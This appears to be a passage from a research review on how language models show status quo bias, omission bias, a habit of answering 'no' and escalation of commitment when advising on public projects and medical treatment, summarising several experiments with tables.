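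Waiting can do irreversible harm too. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay may avoid unrecoverable spending but also allows irreversible warming. Keeping an existing technology can also be a long commitment, as when a country replaces a worn-out gas plant with a new one that will last for decades. An adviser who applies the irreversibility argument only to the new option, such as a wind farm, makes that option look riskier by comparison than it is.

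Sometimes a better design reduces the problem. The UK government suggests looking for ways to build flexibility into projects that are uncertain or hard to reverse, though it cautions that the probabilities used to analyse that flexibility can give a false sense of precision. For a tram, this might mean building one section first and leaving room for the rest.

### What the rival explanations predict

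A model might answer "no" when the councillor asks whether Edinburgh should replace its buses, even though the figures favour the tram. A skewed failure record could explain this answer, but so could status quo bias, omission bias, familiarity or a habit of answering "no". If the question changed, the model's answers would depend on which explanation was right.

| Explanation | What the advice follows | Advice on a troubled tram already under construction |
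|---|---|---|
| Skewed failure record | The model's estimate of success, so pessimism fades when the prompt gives the true base rate | Abandon it |
| Status quo bias | Which option the prompt labels as already in place | Continue |
| Omission bias | Which outcome inaction brings | Continue if work goes on by default, abandon it if work needs a new vote |
| Familiarity | How often text mentions each option | Choose the better-known option |
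| Habit of answering "no" | The wording of the question | "No" to finishing it and "no" to abandoning it |

The prediction about base rates is useful but not decisive. A model might ignore the rate in the prompt, or treat it as irrelevant to Edinburgh, and stay pessimistic even though skewed text caused the pessimism. And if stories of failed projects have made it pessimistic about change in general, a base rate for trams might not help, and its advice would depend on which option is labelled the status quo, just as in status quo bias. Telling this general pessimism apart from status quo bias would probably require changing the training text, because both could produce the same answers.

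A troubled project offers another way to tell the explanations apart. Suppose a council has spent £800 million on a tram line that will bring £1.2 billion in benefits if it opens and nothing if it doesn't. The money already spent is a sunk cost, which the UK government tells appraisers to leave out. If finishing the line costs another £900 million, the council should finish it, because it gains £300 million from here even though the project as a whole loses £500 million. If finishing costs £1.4 billion, the council should stop.

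A model that is too pessimistic about trams might recommend abandoning the line in both cases, because it would predict that the £900 million will grow. A model with status quo bias would tend to recommend finishing the line in both. The two explanations therefore predict opposite advice once construction has started, although both predict advice against building before then.

People often finish projects they should abandon. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treat sunk costs as one source of status quo bias and cite the Teton Dam in the United States. An investigation into the dam's failure found that the agency responsible had never halted a dam once construction had begun, even when safety flaws came to light. Lockheed kept building its unprofitable L-1011 airliner in the hope of recovering what it had spent. The company's shares rose 18% the day after it announced the cancellation.

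At least one language model doesn't seem to be swayed by sunk costs. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model, with and without sunk costs, and varied the subject, the persona and whether the prompt named the effect. The effect was exactly zero in nine of twelve conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the others, with 160 responses in each. This is evidence against one reason a model might continue a failing project. It doesn't show that the model would abandon projects too readily, because the experiment measured how past spending affected the model's answers, not whether it judged the projects correctly.

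The main difficulty in testing for status quo bias is writing prompts that change only the status quo label. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, points out that earlier prompts often combined a statement that an option is in place, a preselected choice, and a hint that somebody recommends it. Earlier results also conflict, since one set of models preferred change on average while experiments with different prompts found a preference for the status quo.

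Testing for omission bias requires a scenario like the lapsing bus contracts, modelled on those of Ritov and Baron. There is some reason to take omission bias seriously as an explanation, because *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models showed a stronger omission bias than people. However, that study used only 13 pairs of scenarios and focused on moral choices.

A model influenced by familiarity would prefer whichever option it has read more about, even if that option is a famous new technology and the incumbent is obscure. It would still have this preference when the prompt states the success rates of both options.

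A habit of answering "no" is the easiest of these to detect. A model that answers "no" to both "Should the city build the tram?" and "Should the city keep its buses?" has contradicted itself if those are the only two options. If only the first question were asked, the habit would look like caution about trams.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model follows a default. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gave models a pre-filled choice in two games about cooperation. Models were less likely to follow the default when told they were allowed to use it, and more likely when instructed to use it. The phrasing mattered more than which model was playing, and a trivial change could turn the same model from resistant to compliant. Advice on a tram is a different task, but a model's answer to a single phrasing of the councillor's question would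 be weak evidence of any of these biases.

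## Experiments that change which option is already in place

Three experiments have used frame swaps to test language models for status quo bias. The models leaned towards the option already in place in one experiment and away from it in another. The most recent experiment did not confirm an effect.

None of these experiments changed the text a model learned from, so they can't show whether the record of failed projects caused a bias. Like any test that swaps which option is already in place, they can detect only a general bias for or against change, not pessimism about a particular technology such as trams.

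### Leaning towards the current option, and away from it

The clearest lean towards the status quo comes from a road safety question that Samuelson and Zeckhauser put to students in 1988. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave it to five models released between 2023 and early 2025. In the question, a national commission divides its budget between making cars safer and making highways safer, and the model picks one of four splits: 70% for cars and 30% for highways, 60/40, 50/50 or 30/70. The researchers presented each split in turn as the current budget.

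The researchers wanted to know how well models simulate people, so they gave each model 24 characters to play. They wrote twelve beliefs about how important car and highway safety is, and gave each belief to one character who owned a car and one who didn't. The five models made 6,999 choices in all.

Horton and colleagues then estimated how much being the status quo raised an option's appeal. In their analysis, being the status quo multiplies the odds of choosing an option over each alternative by e^b, where b is estimated separately for each model. If the four splits would otherwise be equally popular, the status quo gets a share of e^b / (e^b + 3), and each of the others gets 1 / (e^b + 3). The shares below follow from their estimates of b.

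| Who chose | Estimate of b | Share when in place | Share when another split is in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.931 | 46% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.911 | 45% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 0.762 | 42% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.703 | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.316 | 31% | 23% |
| People (pooled 1988 results) | – | 38% | 21% |

All five models showed status quo bias. In four of them it was stronger than the human average, and in GPT-4o it was about half that average. The comparison slightly overstates the models' bias relative to people's, because the human figures pool many questions, while the models' figures come from the budget question, which produced the strongest effect when Xiao and colleagues reran four of the original questions.

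The models also preferred small changes to large ones. In a second version of the analysis, which fitted the choices almost as well, each extra 10 percentage points away from the current budget cut a split's chances of being chosen by about a third in GPT-4 and by 18% in Claude Sonnet 3.7. A model with the same preference in transport advice might suggest a new bus lane more readily than a tram, even if it didn't advise against all change.

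These numbers may not measure bias in advice, partly because the models were playing characters. A model that plays a car owner may reproduce a human bias that it wouldn't show as an adviser. In the same paper's experiment on dividing money, models without a character chose very differently from the human participants, while models with a character mostly did what the character would do.

The prompt's wording may also have contributed to the preference for the current split. When the current budget was 60/40, for instance, the prompt described the 70/30 split as a cut to the highway programme and a matching rise for cars. Keeping the current split was the only choice that didn't cut either programme's budget, so some of the preference could be reluctance to impose a loss.

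The models' training data very probably included descriptions of the 1988 experiment as well. Horton and colleagues checked for memorised results in a different experiment, on whether price rises are fair, by translating and rewording the question. They report no such check for the budget question. The evidence is also narrower than the number of choices suggests, since each model was given only 96 different prompts (24 characters, each with four possible status quos).

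Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, got the opposite result. They tested 20 models from eight developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. They used 1,000 test cases for each of 30 biases, drawn from 200 management scenarios, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to move a drug into Phase III trials. GPT-4o filled in the details in the researchers' templates. The researchers checked 300 cases by hand and found flaws in three.

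In the status quo cases, the model chooses between two options, and the prompt presents one of them as current. The model then gets the same choice with the other option presented as current. It answers both times on a seven-point scale, and the two answers produce a score between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model shows the same bias that people do.

Most of the 30 biases had a positive average. Status quo bias was one of only two with a strongly negative average, which means the models tended to prefer whichever option was not already in place. GPT-4o scored 0.43 in the direction of change.

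The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. In most of the tests, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a one-step difference scores 0.5 when the answers are 1 and 2 but only 0.14 when they are 6 and 7.

This result is evidence against the idea that stories of failed projects have biased models against change in general, since that bias should have made them favour the status quo here too. Management may be an exception because business writers often praise innovation and warn against complacency, but that is a guess. A model could plausibly tend to recommend change in a marketing department and advise against it in a city's transport system.

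*CogBias* reused the cases written by Malberg and colleagues to test GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Its main results combine status quo bias with misuse of base rates, attachment to sunk costs, and anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number). Wording meant to trigger a bias moved the models' answers by an average of −2.7 to −7.7 points on a 100-point scale. These averages are weak evidence about status quo bias in particular, because a preference for change on some cases could cancel out a familiar human bias on others.

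*CogBias* found that prompts meant to reduce bias made this group of biases slightly worse. With these prompts, the models' answers agreed 4.4% less with the ones they gave when nothing in the prompt encouraged a bias. Changing the models' internal activity directly worked better, cutting the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% across the whole benchmark. For this group of biases, however, it also lowered Qwen's scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 points. So telling a model to ignore the status quo may not make its advice more accurate.

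### A label that carries no information

A November 2026 experiment by Jhang separates three cues that earlier prompts often mixed together. It uses 32 everyday decisions about things like software settings, insurance add-ons and subscriptions. Each decision has two options and no switching cost, and the model states the probability that one particular option is better for the person in the story.

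Each decision comes in a neutral version and in versions that add one of three cues:

- a status quo label, which the prompt says was placed at random
- a prefilled default, meaning an option already selected on a form, again at random
- advice from an independent adviser who has reviewed the person's circumstances

Each cue favours one option in one version and the other option in the next. The effect is the difference between the two answers, in percentage points. For example, if a model gave an option 52% when that option carried the label and 48% when the other did, the effect would be 4 points. The table gives the average effects, with 95% intervals for the first two cues.

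| Model | Status quo label | Prefilled default | Informed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 (−1.3 to 1.8) | −1.4 (−3.1 to 0.2) | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.2) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.9) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 71.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.1 (−7.6 to 5.5) | 1.5 (−3.2 to 6.6) | 50.3 |
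| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 (−9.7 to 6.6) | −0.5 (−8.9 to 6.6) | 64.9 |

The advice had a very large effect, so the models were clearly using this part of the prompt. The difference between the columns is roughly what good reasoning would produce, because advice from someone who has looked at a person's circumstances is evidence about which option is better, whereas a randomly placed label gives no information about that.

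Jhang planned twelve formal tests for this experiment, and none confirmed an effect of the label or the default. As Jhang notes, this doesn't prove that there is no effect. A test can miss a real effect if the data are too noisy. To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to show that all its plausible values are too small to matter.

For the four configurations at the top of the table, the intervals lie well within ±5 points, the smallest effect Jhang considered important. A large effect on decisions like these therefore looks unlikely in those models. For gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, an effect of more than 5 points in either direction remains possible.

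Much of the difference is noise. When Jhang repeated 28 of the questions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same number 24 times, gpt-oss-120b 12 times and Qwen3-8B 10 times. Only three of the twelve formal tests directly tested the status quo label. Pilot data had suggested that 32 decisions would be too few to test the label's effect reliably in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, and Jhang ran no formal tests on Qwen3-8B.

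Even the results of exactly zero do not rule out an effect. In those cases, the default made no difference on any of the 32 decisions. But if it mattered in 9% of all such decisions, a sample of 32 would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

The other results contain one hint of a lean toward the status quo. Jhang also asked the models for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. Under this format, gpt-oss-120b favoured the option with the status quo label by 4.0 points (interval 1.0 to 7.0) and the default by 4.6 points (0.4 to 8.7). These were the only two of twelve such comparisons whose intervals excluded zero. Neither was a formal test, so they could easily be chance, but they suggest a small effect might depend on the format in which models are asked to answer.

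### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say what produced the conflict.

| | Road safety budget | Management decisions | Everyday decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the current option is in place | Not stated | Part of a manager's situation | Chance |
| What the model gives | A choice | A rating between two options | A probability |
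| Models | 2023 to early 2025 | 2024 | Mostly 2026 |
| Result | Towards the status quo | Towards change | No confirmed effect |

The most plausible explanation is that the label carries different information in each case. In the budget question, it could imply to a model, as it could to the 1988 students, that somebody had a good reason for the current split. In a management scenario, it may suggest that something is wrong with the current approach, because a manager is reconsidering it. Neither inference is justified when the label is placed at random.

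If this is right, the models were treating "already in place" as evidence and drawing different conclusions from it in different settings. That wouldn't necessarily be bias. A city's long use of buses is some evidence that buses suit it, and a serious proposal for a tram is some evidence that buses no longer do. A model could still give either fact too much weight, but Jhang's experiment wouldn't reveal this. Real status quos are rarely random, and the experiment deliberately removes the information they carry.

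The type of answer could also matter. Suppose a model rates two options as equally good in each of 100 decisions. If it is asked for probabilities, it gives 50% every time, and the label appears to have no effect. If it is asked to choose, it has to break the tie, and it might pick the current option all 100 times. This may be relevant to Jhang's results because GPT-6.1 Sol, whose average answer in the neutral versions was 50.6%, may have rated many of the decisions as close to ties.

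Breaking ties in favour of the status quo does no harm unless the model rates the options as equal when the facts favour the new one. A councillor usually wants a recommendation, so a test that only measures the model's probabilities could miss the kind of bias that matters most.

Differences between models can't easily explain why the results of Horton and colleagues conflict with those of Malberg and colleagues, because both teams tested GPT-4o. The model leaned towards the status quo in the road safety question and towards change in the management scenarios. The prompts must therefore account for at least some of the conflict, unless the two teams used versions of GPT-4o that behaved very differently.

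The null result in 2026 might still be partly due to newer models, which reason much better than GPT-4 did and may be better at ignoring irrelevant labels. The experiments can't settle this either, because none of the three studies tested the new models on the old prompts. The two older models in Jhang's experiment, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, also gave the noisiest answers.

The road safety budget is probably the closest of the three to advice about Edinburgh's trams, since it involves public money and a public body, but it lacks a large project with a history of failures. The Waterloo policy dilemmas, covered in a later section, are closer to energy and climate advice.

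### Whether models keep funding a failing project

Once a council has started building a tram line, status quo bias would push a model's advice too far towards finishing it, while a skewed record of failed projects would push the advice too far towards abandoning it.

Escalation of commitment is people's tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested for it in OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini across 6,500 trials. They adapted a well-known experiment from the 1970s, in which people tended to put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

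In the first study, the model plays a finance executive at a company with falling profits. After seeing ten years of financial data, it invests $10 million in research at one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. It then reads that five years have passed and that the chosen division has done well or badly, and it splits another $20 million between the two. In half of the trials, a predecessor made the original investment instead.

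The later studies change the model's role. In the second, the model is a consultant to the executive. In the third, two instances of the model exchange three rounds of messages before a decision. In the fourth, the model plays an executive who has championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The executive holds stock options tied to that division, fears losing the job, is going through a divorce and has a child's university fees to pay.

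| Situation | Trials | Support for the failing division |
|---|---|---|
| Executive who chose the division | 500 | $4.65 million of $20 million (23%) |
| Executive who inherited the choice | 500 | $5.18 million of $20 million (26%) |
| Consultant, when the executive wants to reinvest | 500 | Backed the plan in 0% of trials |
| Decision-maker with an assistant who only advises | 500, shared with the row below | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
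| Two equals who decide together | 500, shared with the row above | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
| Executive with a personal stake | 2,000 | 69% of $50 million |

On its own, and without a personal stake, the model did not cling to failing investments. It gave the failing division about a quarter of the money, and slightly less when it had made the original choice itself. People in the original experiment showed the reverse pattern. As a consultant, it never backed a plan to reinvest after a bad result. (The paper's other percentages for the consultant are hard to interpret, because it describes them sometimes as support for escalation and sometimes as support for the executive's plan.)

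Other evidence on models that act alone is broadly similar. Sunk costs had almost no effect on gpt-oss-120b in the experiments described earlier. Malberg and colleagues tested escalation of commitment by describing a past decision, presenting new evidence against it, and asking how strongly the model intended to change it. They compared the model's answers when the decision was its own and when it was somebody else's. GPT-4o scored 0.12, a slight tendency to stick with its own decision.

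The results for groups are much less reassuring. Barkett and colleagues found escalation in nearly every trial when two instances of the model decided as equals, and in fewer than half when one had the final say. This may be because equals compromise by continuing to fund both divisions, or because each instance agrees too readily with the other's first suggestion. Advice from several agents working together could be more prone to escalation than advice from one.

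The study that gives the model a personal stake is weaker evidence about advice. An executive whose stock options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, whatever has already been spent. The prompt also tells the model to think as a leader who faces sunk costs and is concerned about reputation. The result shows that o4-mini can convincingly play an executive with a conflict of interest. A councillor asking for neutral advice would not normally give a model any of these motives.

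### Abandoning projects too soon

In the first study by Barkett and colleagues, o4-mini moved most of the money away from the failing division. An unbiased adviser who read the accounts might do the same, so this result does not by itself show that models give up too easily. When the chosen division had done well, the model gave it about $14 million of the $20 million, so its allocations followed the reported results rather than a general expectation of failure.

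The design couldn't have revealed general pessimism anyway, because the model had to spend the full $20 million on the two divisions. It couldn't hold money back even if it predicted that all research projects would disappoint. There is also no correct split to compare the answers with, since five bad years might mean that a division doesn't deserve more investment or that it badly needs it.

Malberg and colleagues found a strong preference for change in one other test, which gives a stronger hint of overreaction to failure. It tests for the disposition effect, the human tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. The model owns two assets, one of which has recently risen by 10% to 50% while the other has fallen by a similar range, and it chooses which to sell. The test then reverses which asset rose and which fell.

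The models strongly preferred to sell whichever asset had fallen, and GPT-4o scored 0.84 in that direction. A recent fall alone is a weak reason to sell, because it does little to predict what the asset will do next. The models might therefore be giving too much weight to bad news, or they might have learned the standard warning in many investing books against holding on to losing investments. Either way, selling a share is much easier than abandoning a half-built tram line, and the seller gets the share's current value back.

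The main gap in this evidence is that tests for escalation only penalise continuing a project that should be stopped. In the earlier example, whether the council should finish the half-built tram line depended on the remaining cost, but experiments on escalation resemble only the case where it should stop. A model that abandoned every troubled project would look perfectly rational in these experiments, and would then advise the council to give up a line worth finishing.

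## Preference for inaction in moral and medical advice

A frame swap for omission bias presents a dilemma twice with the same two outcomes, and reverses which one follows if nobody acts.

*OMIT the Action*, a benchmark from October 2026, gives the example of a decision about surgery in two versions. In one, the patient has no operation scheduled, and the model decides whether to arrange one. In the other, the operation is already scheduled, and the model decides whether to cancel it. The patient's condition and the risks are the same in both versions, so a consistent adviser would favour the same outcome.

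| "Arrange the operation?" | "Cancel the scheduled operation?" | Meaning of the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistently favours operating |
| No | Yes | Consistently favours not operating |
| No | No | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias |

The model's answers show a bias toward inaction only if it says no both to arranging the operation and to cancelling it. Saying no to arranging it is not enough evidence, because the operation may be a bad idea.

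As with the 1988 budget question, though, the default may be informative, because a scheduled operation suggests that a surgeon found a reason to operate. A fairer version would have a clerk book the operation before any doctor had seen the patient.

### How models compare with people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the main comparison of models with people. In its first study, several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good. The other 13, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, set costs and benefits against moral rules.

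In those 13, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) gives an example close to policy advice. When asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health, the models tended to recommend keeping the status quo.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) favored inaction on questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that helps many people. The models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time when it required no action, but about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

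The gap of about 49 percentage points is a better measure of omission bias than the 99.25%, which also reflects the models' altruism. If both averages cover the same dilemmas, the models must have preferred inaction in both versions roughly half the time.

In their third study, Cheung and colleagues compared the models with 491 people on everyday situations adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models again showed a strong omission bias.

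A fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the bias. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed the bias strongly, while the version with only pretraining did not. This is evidence against the record of failed projects as the cause of this particular bias, since the pretrained version had already learned from text about those failures. But the study tested only one family of models, and its dilemmas weren't about large projects.

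Cheung and colleagues didn't test whether the advice changes what people think. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that language models persuaded people as much as human advisers did in everyday moral dilemmas, even though people rated the humans as more trustworthy.

### The habit of answering "no"

A habit of answering "no" can produce the same pair of answers as omission bias. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask about the inaction as well as the action:

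| Question | Answer from omission bias | Answer from a habit of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| No operation scheduled: "Arrange one?" | No | No |
| No operation scheduled: "Leave it unscheduled?" | Yes | No |
| Operation scheduled: "Cancel it?" | No | No |
| Operation scheduled: "Let it go ahead?" | Yes | No |

In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded their dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and found both biases in the models. Most models tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not show this bias. 404 Media reported that in the Reddit dilemmas, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models.

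The bias also appears outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks, and found the opposite. When the researchers changed the answer options on English questions from a neutral A and B to "yes" and "no", the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. This happened whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

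Newer models are more varied. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models, using 20 moral dilemmas. A typical yes/no question ties together the judgment, the word that expresses it, and the position of that word in the list of options. Huang varied these separately, for example by asking whether the model approves of an action and then whether it opposes that action.

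On a scale where −1 is the strongest possible pull towards "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without reasoning first. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed last accounted for the rest. The model therefore answered "no" almost regardless of what "no" meant. When it reasoned first, it scored −0.21.

GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, showed almost no lean in ordinary yes/no questions. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, Luna without reasoning leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42, approving when asked whether it approved and opposing when asked whether it opposed. A change of labels alone might therefore make a model look biased towards action.

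These habits may matter less in ordinary advice than in tests, because people seldom demand a one-word answer. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the answers. The models committed to a course of action in 97.5% of their answers, and the classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. The decisions closely matched the models' numerical ratings of the same options. A councillor who asks for a written recommendation on the tram is therefore probably less affected by these habits than one who asks for "yes" or "no".

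### Inaction in ambiguous dilemmas

*OMIT the Action* uses 218 pairs of scenarios, far more than Cheung and colleagues did. The researchers started with 680 morally ambiguous scenarios and had GPT-5 write two versions of each. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to end its suffering. The friend waits for the driver's word in one version and will go ahead unless the driver objects in the other. The researchers told GPT-5 not to have a boss or other superior carry out the action, because a model might then answer "no" out of deference.

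Eight models answered "yes" or "no" to each version, with no room to explain.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

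In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. The drop was steepest for Llama, from 49% to 11%. Size may not be the only cause, because models in a family can also differ in their training. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias but by far the highest rate of action bias, so its omission bias alone would make it seem more reliable than it is.

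The researchers also tested five other models, including some newer ones. Their omission bias ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. GPT-4o was also one of the four models in the PNAS study by Cheung and colleagues, where the average effect was much larger, so the choice of dilemmas clearly matters a lot.

These rates overstate how often the bias would appear in advice generally, because the researchers selected scenarios that provoke disagreement. They had a model answer all 657 usable pairs from five philosophical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept a pair only if one viewpoint consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. For the eight main models, the rate of omission bias averaged 30% on the selected pairs, 17% on a random sample of all pairs, and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. For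 the five additional models, the rates were 17%, 8% and 6%. Even the rejected pairs came from scenarios chosen for their ambiguity.

It makes sense that the bias appears when there is disagreement. Huang found that the way a question is put changes a model's answer most when the model rates the two options about equally, and hardly at all when it clearly prefers one. If the same holds for advice on tram projects, a preference for inaction would mainly change close decisions, as would a skewed record of past projects.

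OMIT is also limited because "no" means inaction in both versions of every pair, so a model that answered "no" to everything would score 100% for omission bias. Of the questions in the surgery example, the benchmark uses only the two on which omission bias and a habit of answering "no" predict the same answer, so its rates may combine the two. The habit can't be equally strong on every test, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" almost automatically in Huang's test without reasoning, but it answered "no" to both questions in only 18% of OMIT pairs.

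### Prompts that were meant to help

The OMIT researchers also tried four prompts intended to reduce the bias. These are averages over the eight main models:

| Prompt | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |
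| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |

Asking models to imagine the default reversed nearly doubled the bias, even though it is close to asking them to run the test on themselves. The researchers suggest that a model that starts with a tentative "no" uses the remaining steps to justify it. This would explain why both prompts that asked for an early answer increased the bias, while the two that put reasoning first reduced it.

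Llama-3.1-8B worsened the moral-principle prompt's overall result, because the prompt raised that model's omission bias from 49% to 90%. Across the other seven models, the prompt cut average omission bias from 27% to 11%, about as much as step-by-step thinking did.

Some of the improvement came from replacing omission bias with action bias. Models had chosen inaction twice in 517 cases. When they answered again after thinking step by step, they became consistent in 270 cases, still chose inaction both times in 174, and chose action both times in 73. For Llama-3.1-70B, step-by-step thinking reduced omission bias from 11% to 9% but raised action bias from 5% to 17%, so its answers became less consistent overall.

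With step-by-step thinking, the eight models on average chose inaction both times about as often as they chose action both times. Many current models reason before they answer, so this row is probably a better guide to their advice than the row for immediate answers. It suggests that these models may still be inconsistent about hard moral choices without leaning towards inaction overall.

### Treatment decisions

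The most direct medical evidence shows some models leaning towards action. It concerns brain aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery that can burst. Doctors who find one before it bursts can repair it or monitor it.

*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared the advice of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with the decisions of a team of specialists. The models agreed with the team in 72% to 80% of cases. When ChatGPT disagreed, it tended to recommend treatment where the team had advised observation, and this held for all four ways the researchers presented the case. Gemini showed this tendency only when the prompt described the patient in the third person, and Claude showed no significant tendency in either direction. No model tended towards too little treatment.

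In *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations*, ChatGPT and Gemini again favoured treatment more than the specialists did. In seven of the eight cases where the three models disagreed, only Claude advised observation. The specialists' caution has a basis in large studies, which found an annual rupture risk of around 0.5% to 1%. If the risk stays constant, it adds up to 5% to 10% over ten years, which the patient would have to weigh against the immediate risks of a procedure.

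The lean towards treatment may arise because people write far more about aneurysms that burst than about those that never cause trouble. The same kind of reporting bias that could make a model's advice on trams too pessimistic would then make it recommend surgery too often. This is only a guess, since neither study examined training text, and the specialists' decisions aren't always right.

A broader audit is harder to interpret. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models whether to endorse a proposed action in each of 60 medical dilemmas. The share of "yes" answers was 44% for DeepSeek-R1, 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 39% for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 17% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's low figure fits the pattern of more omission bias in smaller models, but it could equally come from a tendency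 to answer "no", since the researchers asked each question in only one direction. They also set no right answers, so the low figure could even be correct.

Hospital decisions about continuing or resuming treatment would be a natural place to look for status quo bias. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on four such either-or decisions, including whether to give a blood transfusion at a borderline hemoglobin level. The study repeated each question five times to measure how much the answers varied, but didn't reverse which treatment the patient was already receiving.

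No published study seems to have run a frame swap on realistic clinical cases. Vaccination would be a good case, because a school can either vaccinate only children whose parents opt in or vaccinate every child whose parents don't opt out.

### Outdated guidelines

A model may recommend an older treatment only because it lacks the updated advice. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, tested GPT-4 on hepatitis B in April 2024, a few days after the World Health Organization replaced its 2015 guidelines. They wrote five cases for which the old and new guidelines give different advice. One concerned a 36-year-old man with abnormal liver tests and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. The new guidelines lowered the threshold for treating someone like him from 20,000 units to 2,000.

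Seven doctors judged GPT-4's answers. On average, they found that 51% agreed with the new guidelines when the model relied on its own knowledge, and 91% did when the researchers attached the new guidelines. Without the attachment, the model mostly followed the 2015 version.

These errors seem to come from outdated knowledge, since GPT-4's training had ended before the new guidelines appeared, and they mostly disappeared when the model could read the new guidelines. But leaving the 36-year-old untreated is also what omission bias would produce, and following the older guideline resembles attachment to established practice.

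The explanations lead to different predictions for a patient already taking a newly recommended drug. A model with outdated knowledge might advise going back to the older drug, while a model with status quo bias would advise staying on the new one. Siepmann and colleagues didn't test this case. They asked what the guidelines recommend, which a model could report correctly while still giving biased advice about what a patient should do.

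A model might still favour the 2015 advice even if its training text included the new guideline. A model trained in 2025 could have seen both versions, along with nine years of writing about the older one. Familiarity would then be a likely cause of the preference.

Some evidence suggests that models favor familiar recommendations in medicine. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* gave three models 30 cases with a choice between American and non-American recommendations. Each model chose the American option 27 times, and 24 to 26 times when the prompts were in French. American guidelines probably make up more of the training text, but the results can't establish that as the reason.

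### When it is right to keep an established treatment

Suppose an older drug works for 60% of patients and a new one for 70%. If their side effects and costs are similar, the new drug is the better choice for someone starting treatment. But a patient who has done well on the older drug for two years is very likely among the 60% it helps. If the older drug has a 95% chance of continuing to work for that patient, switching to a drug with a 70% chance of working would be a mistake.

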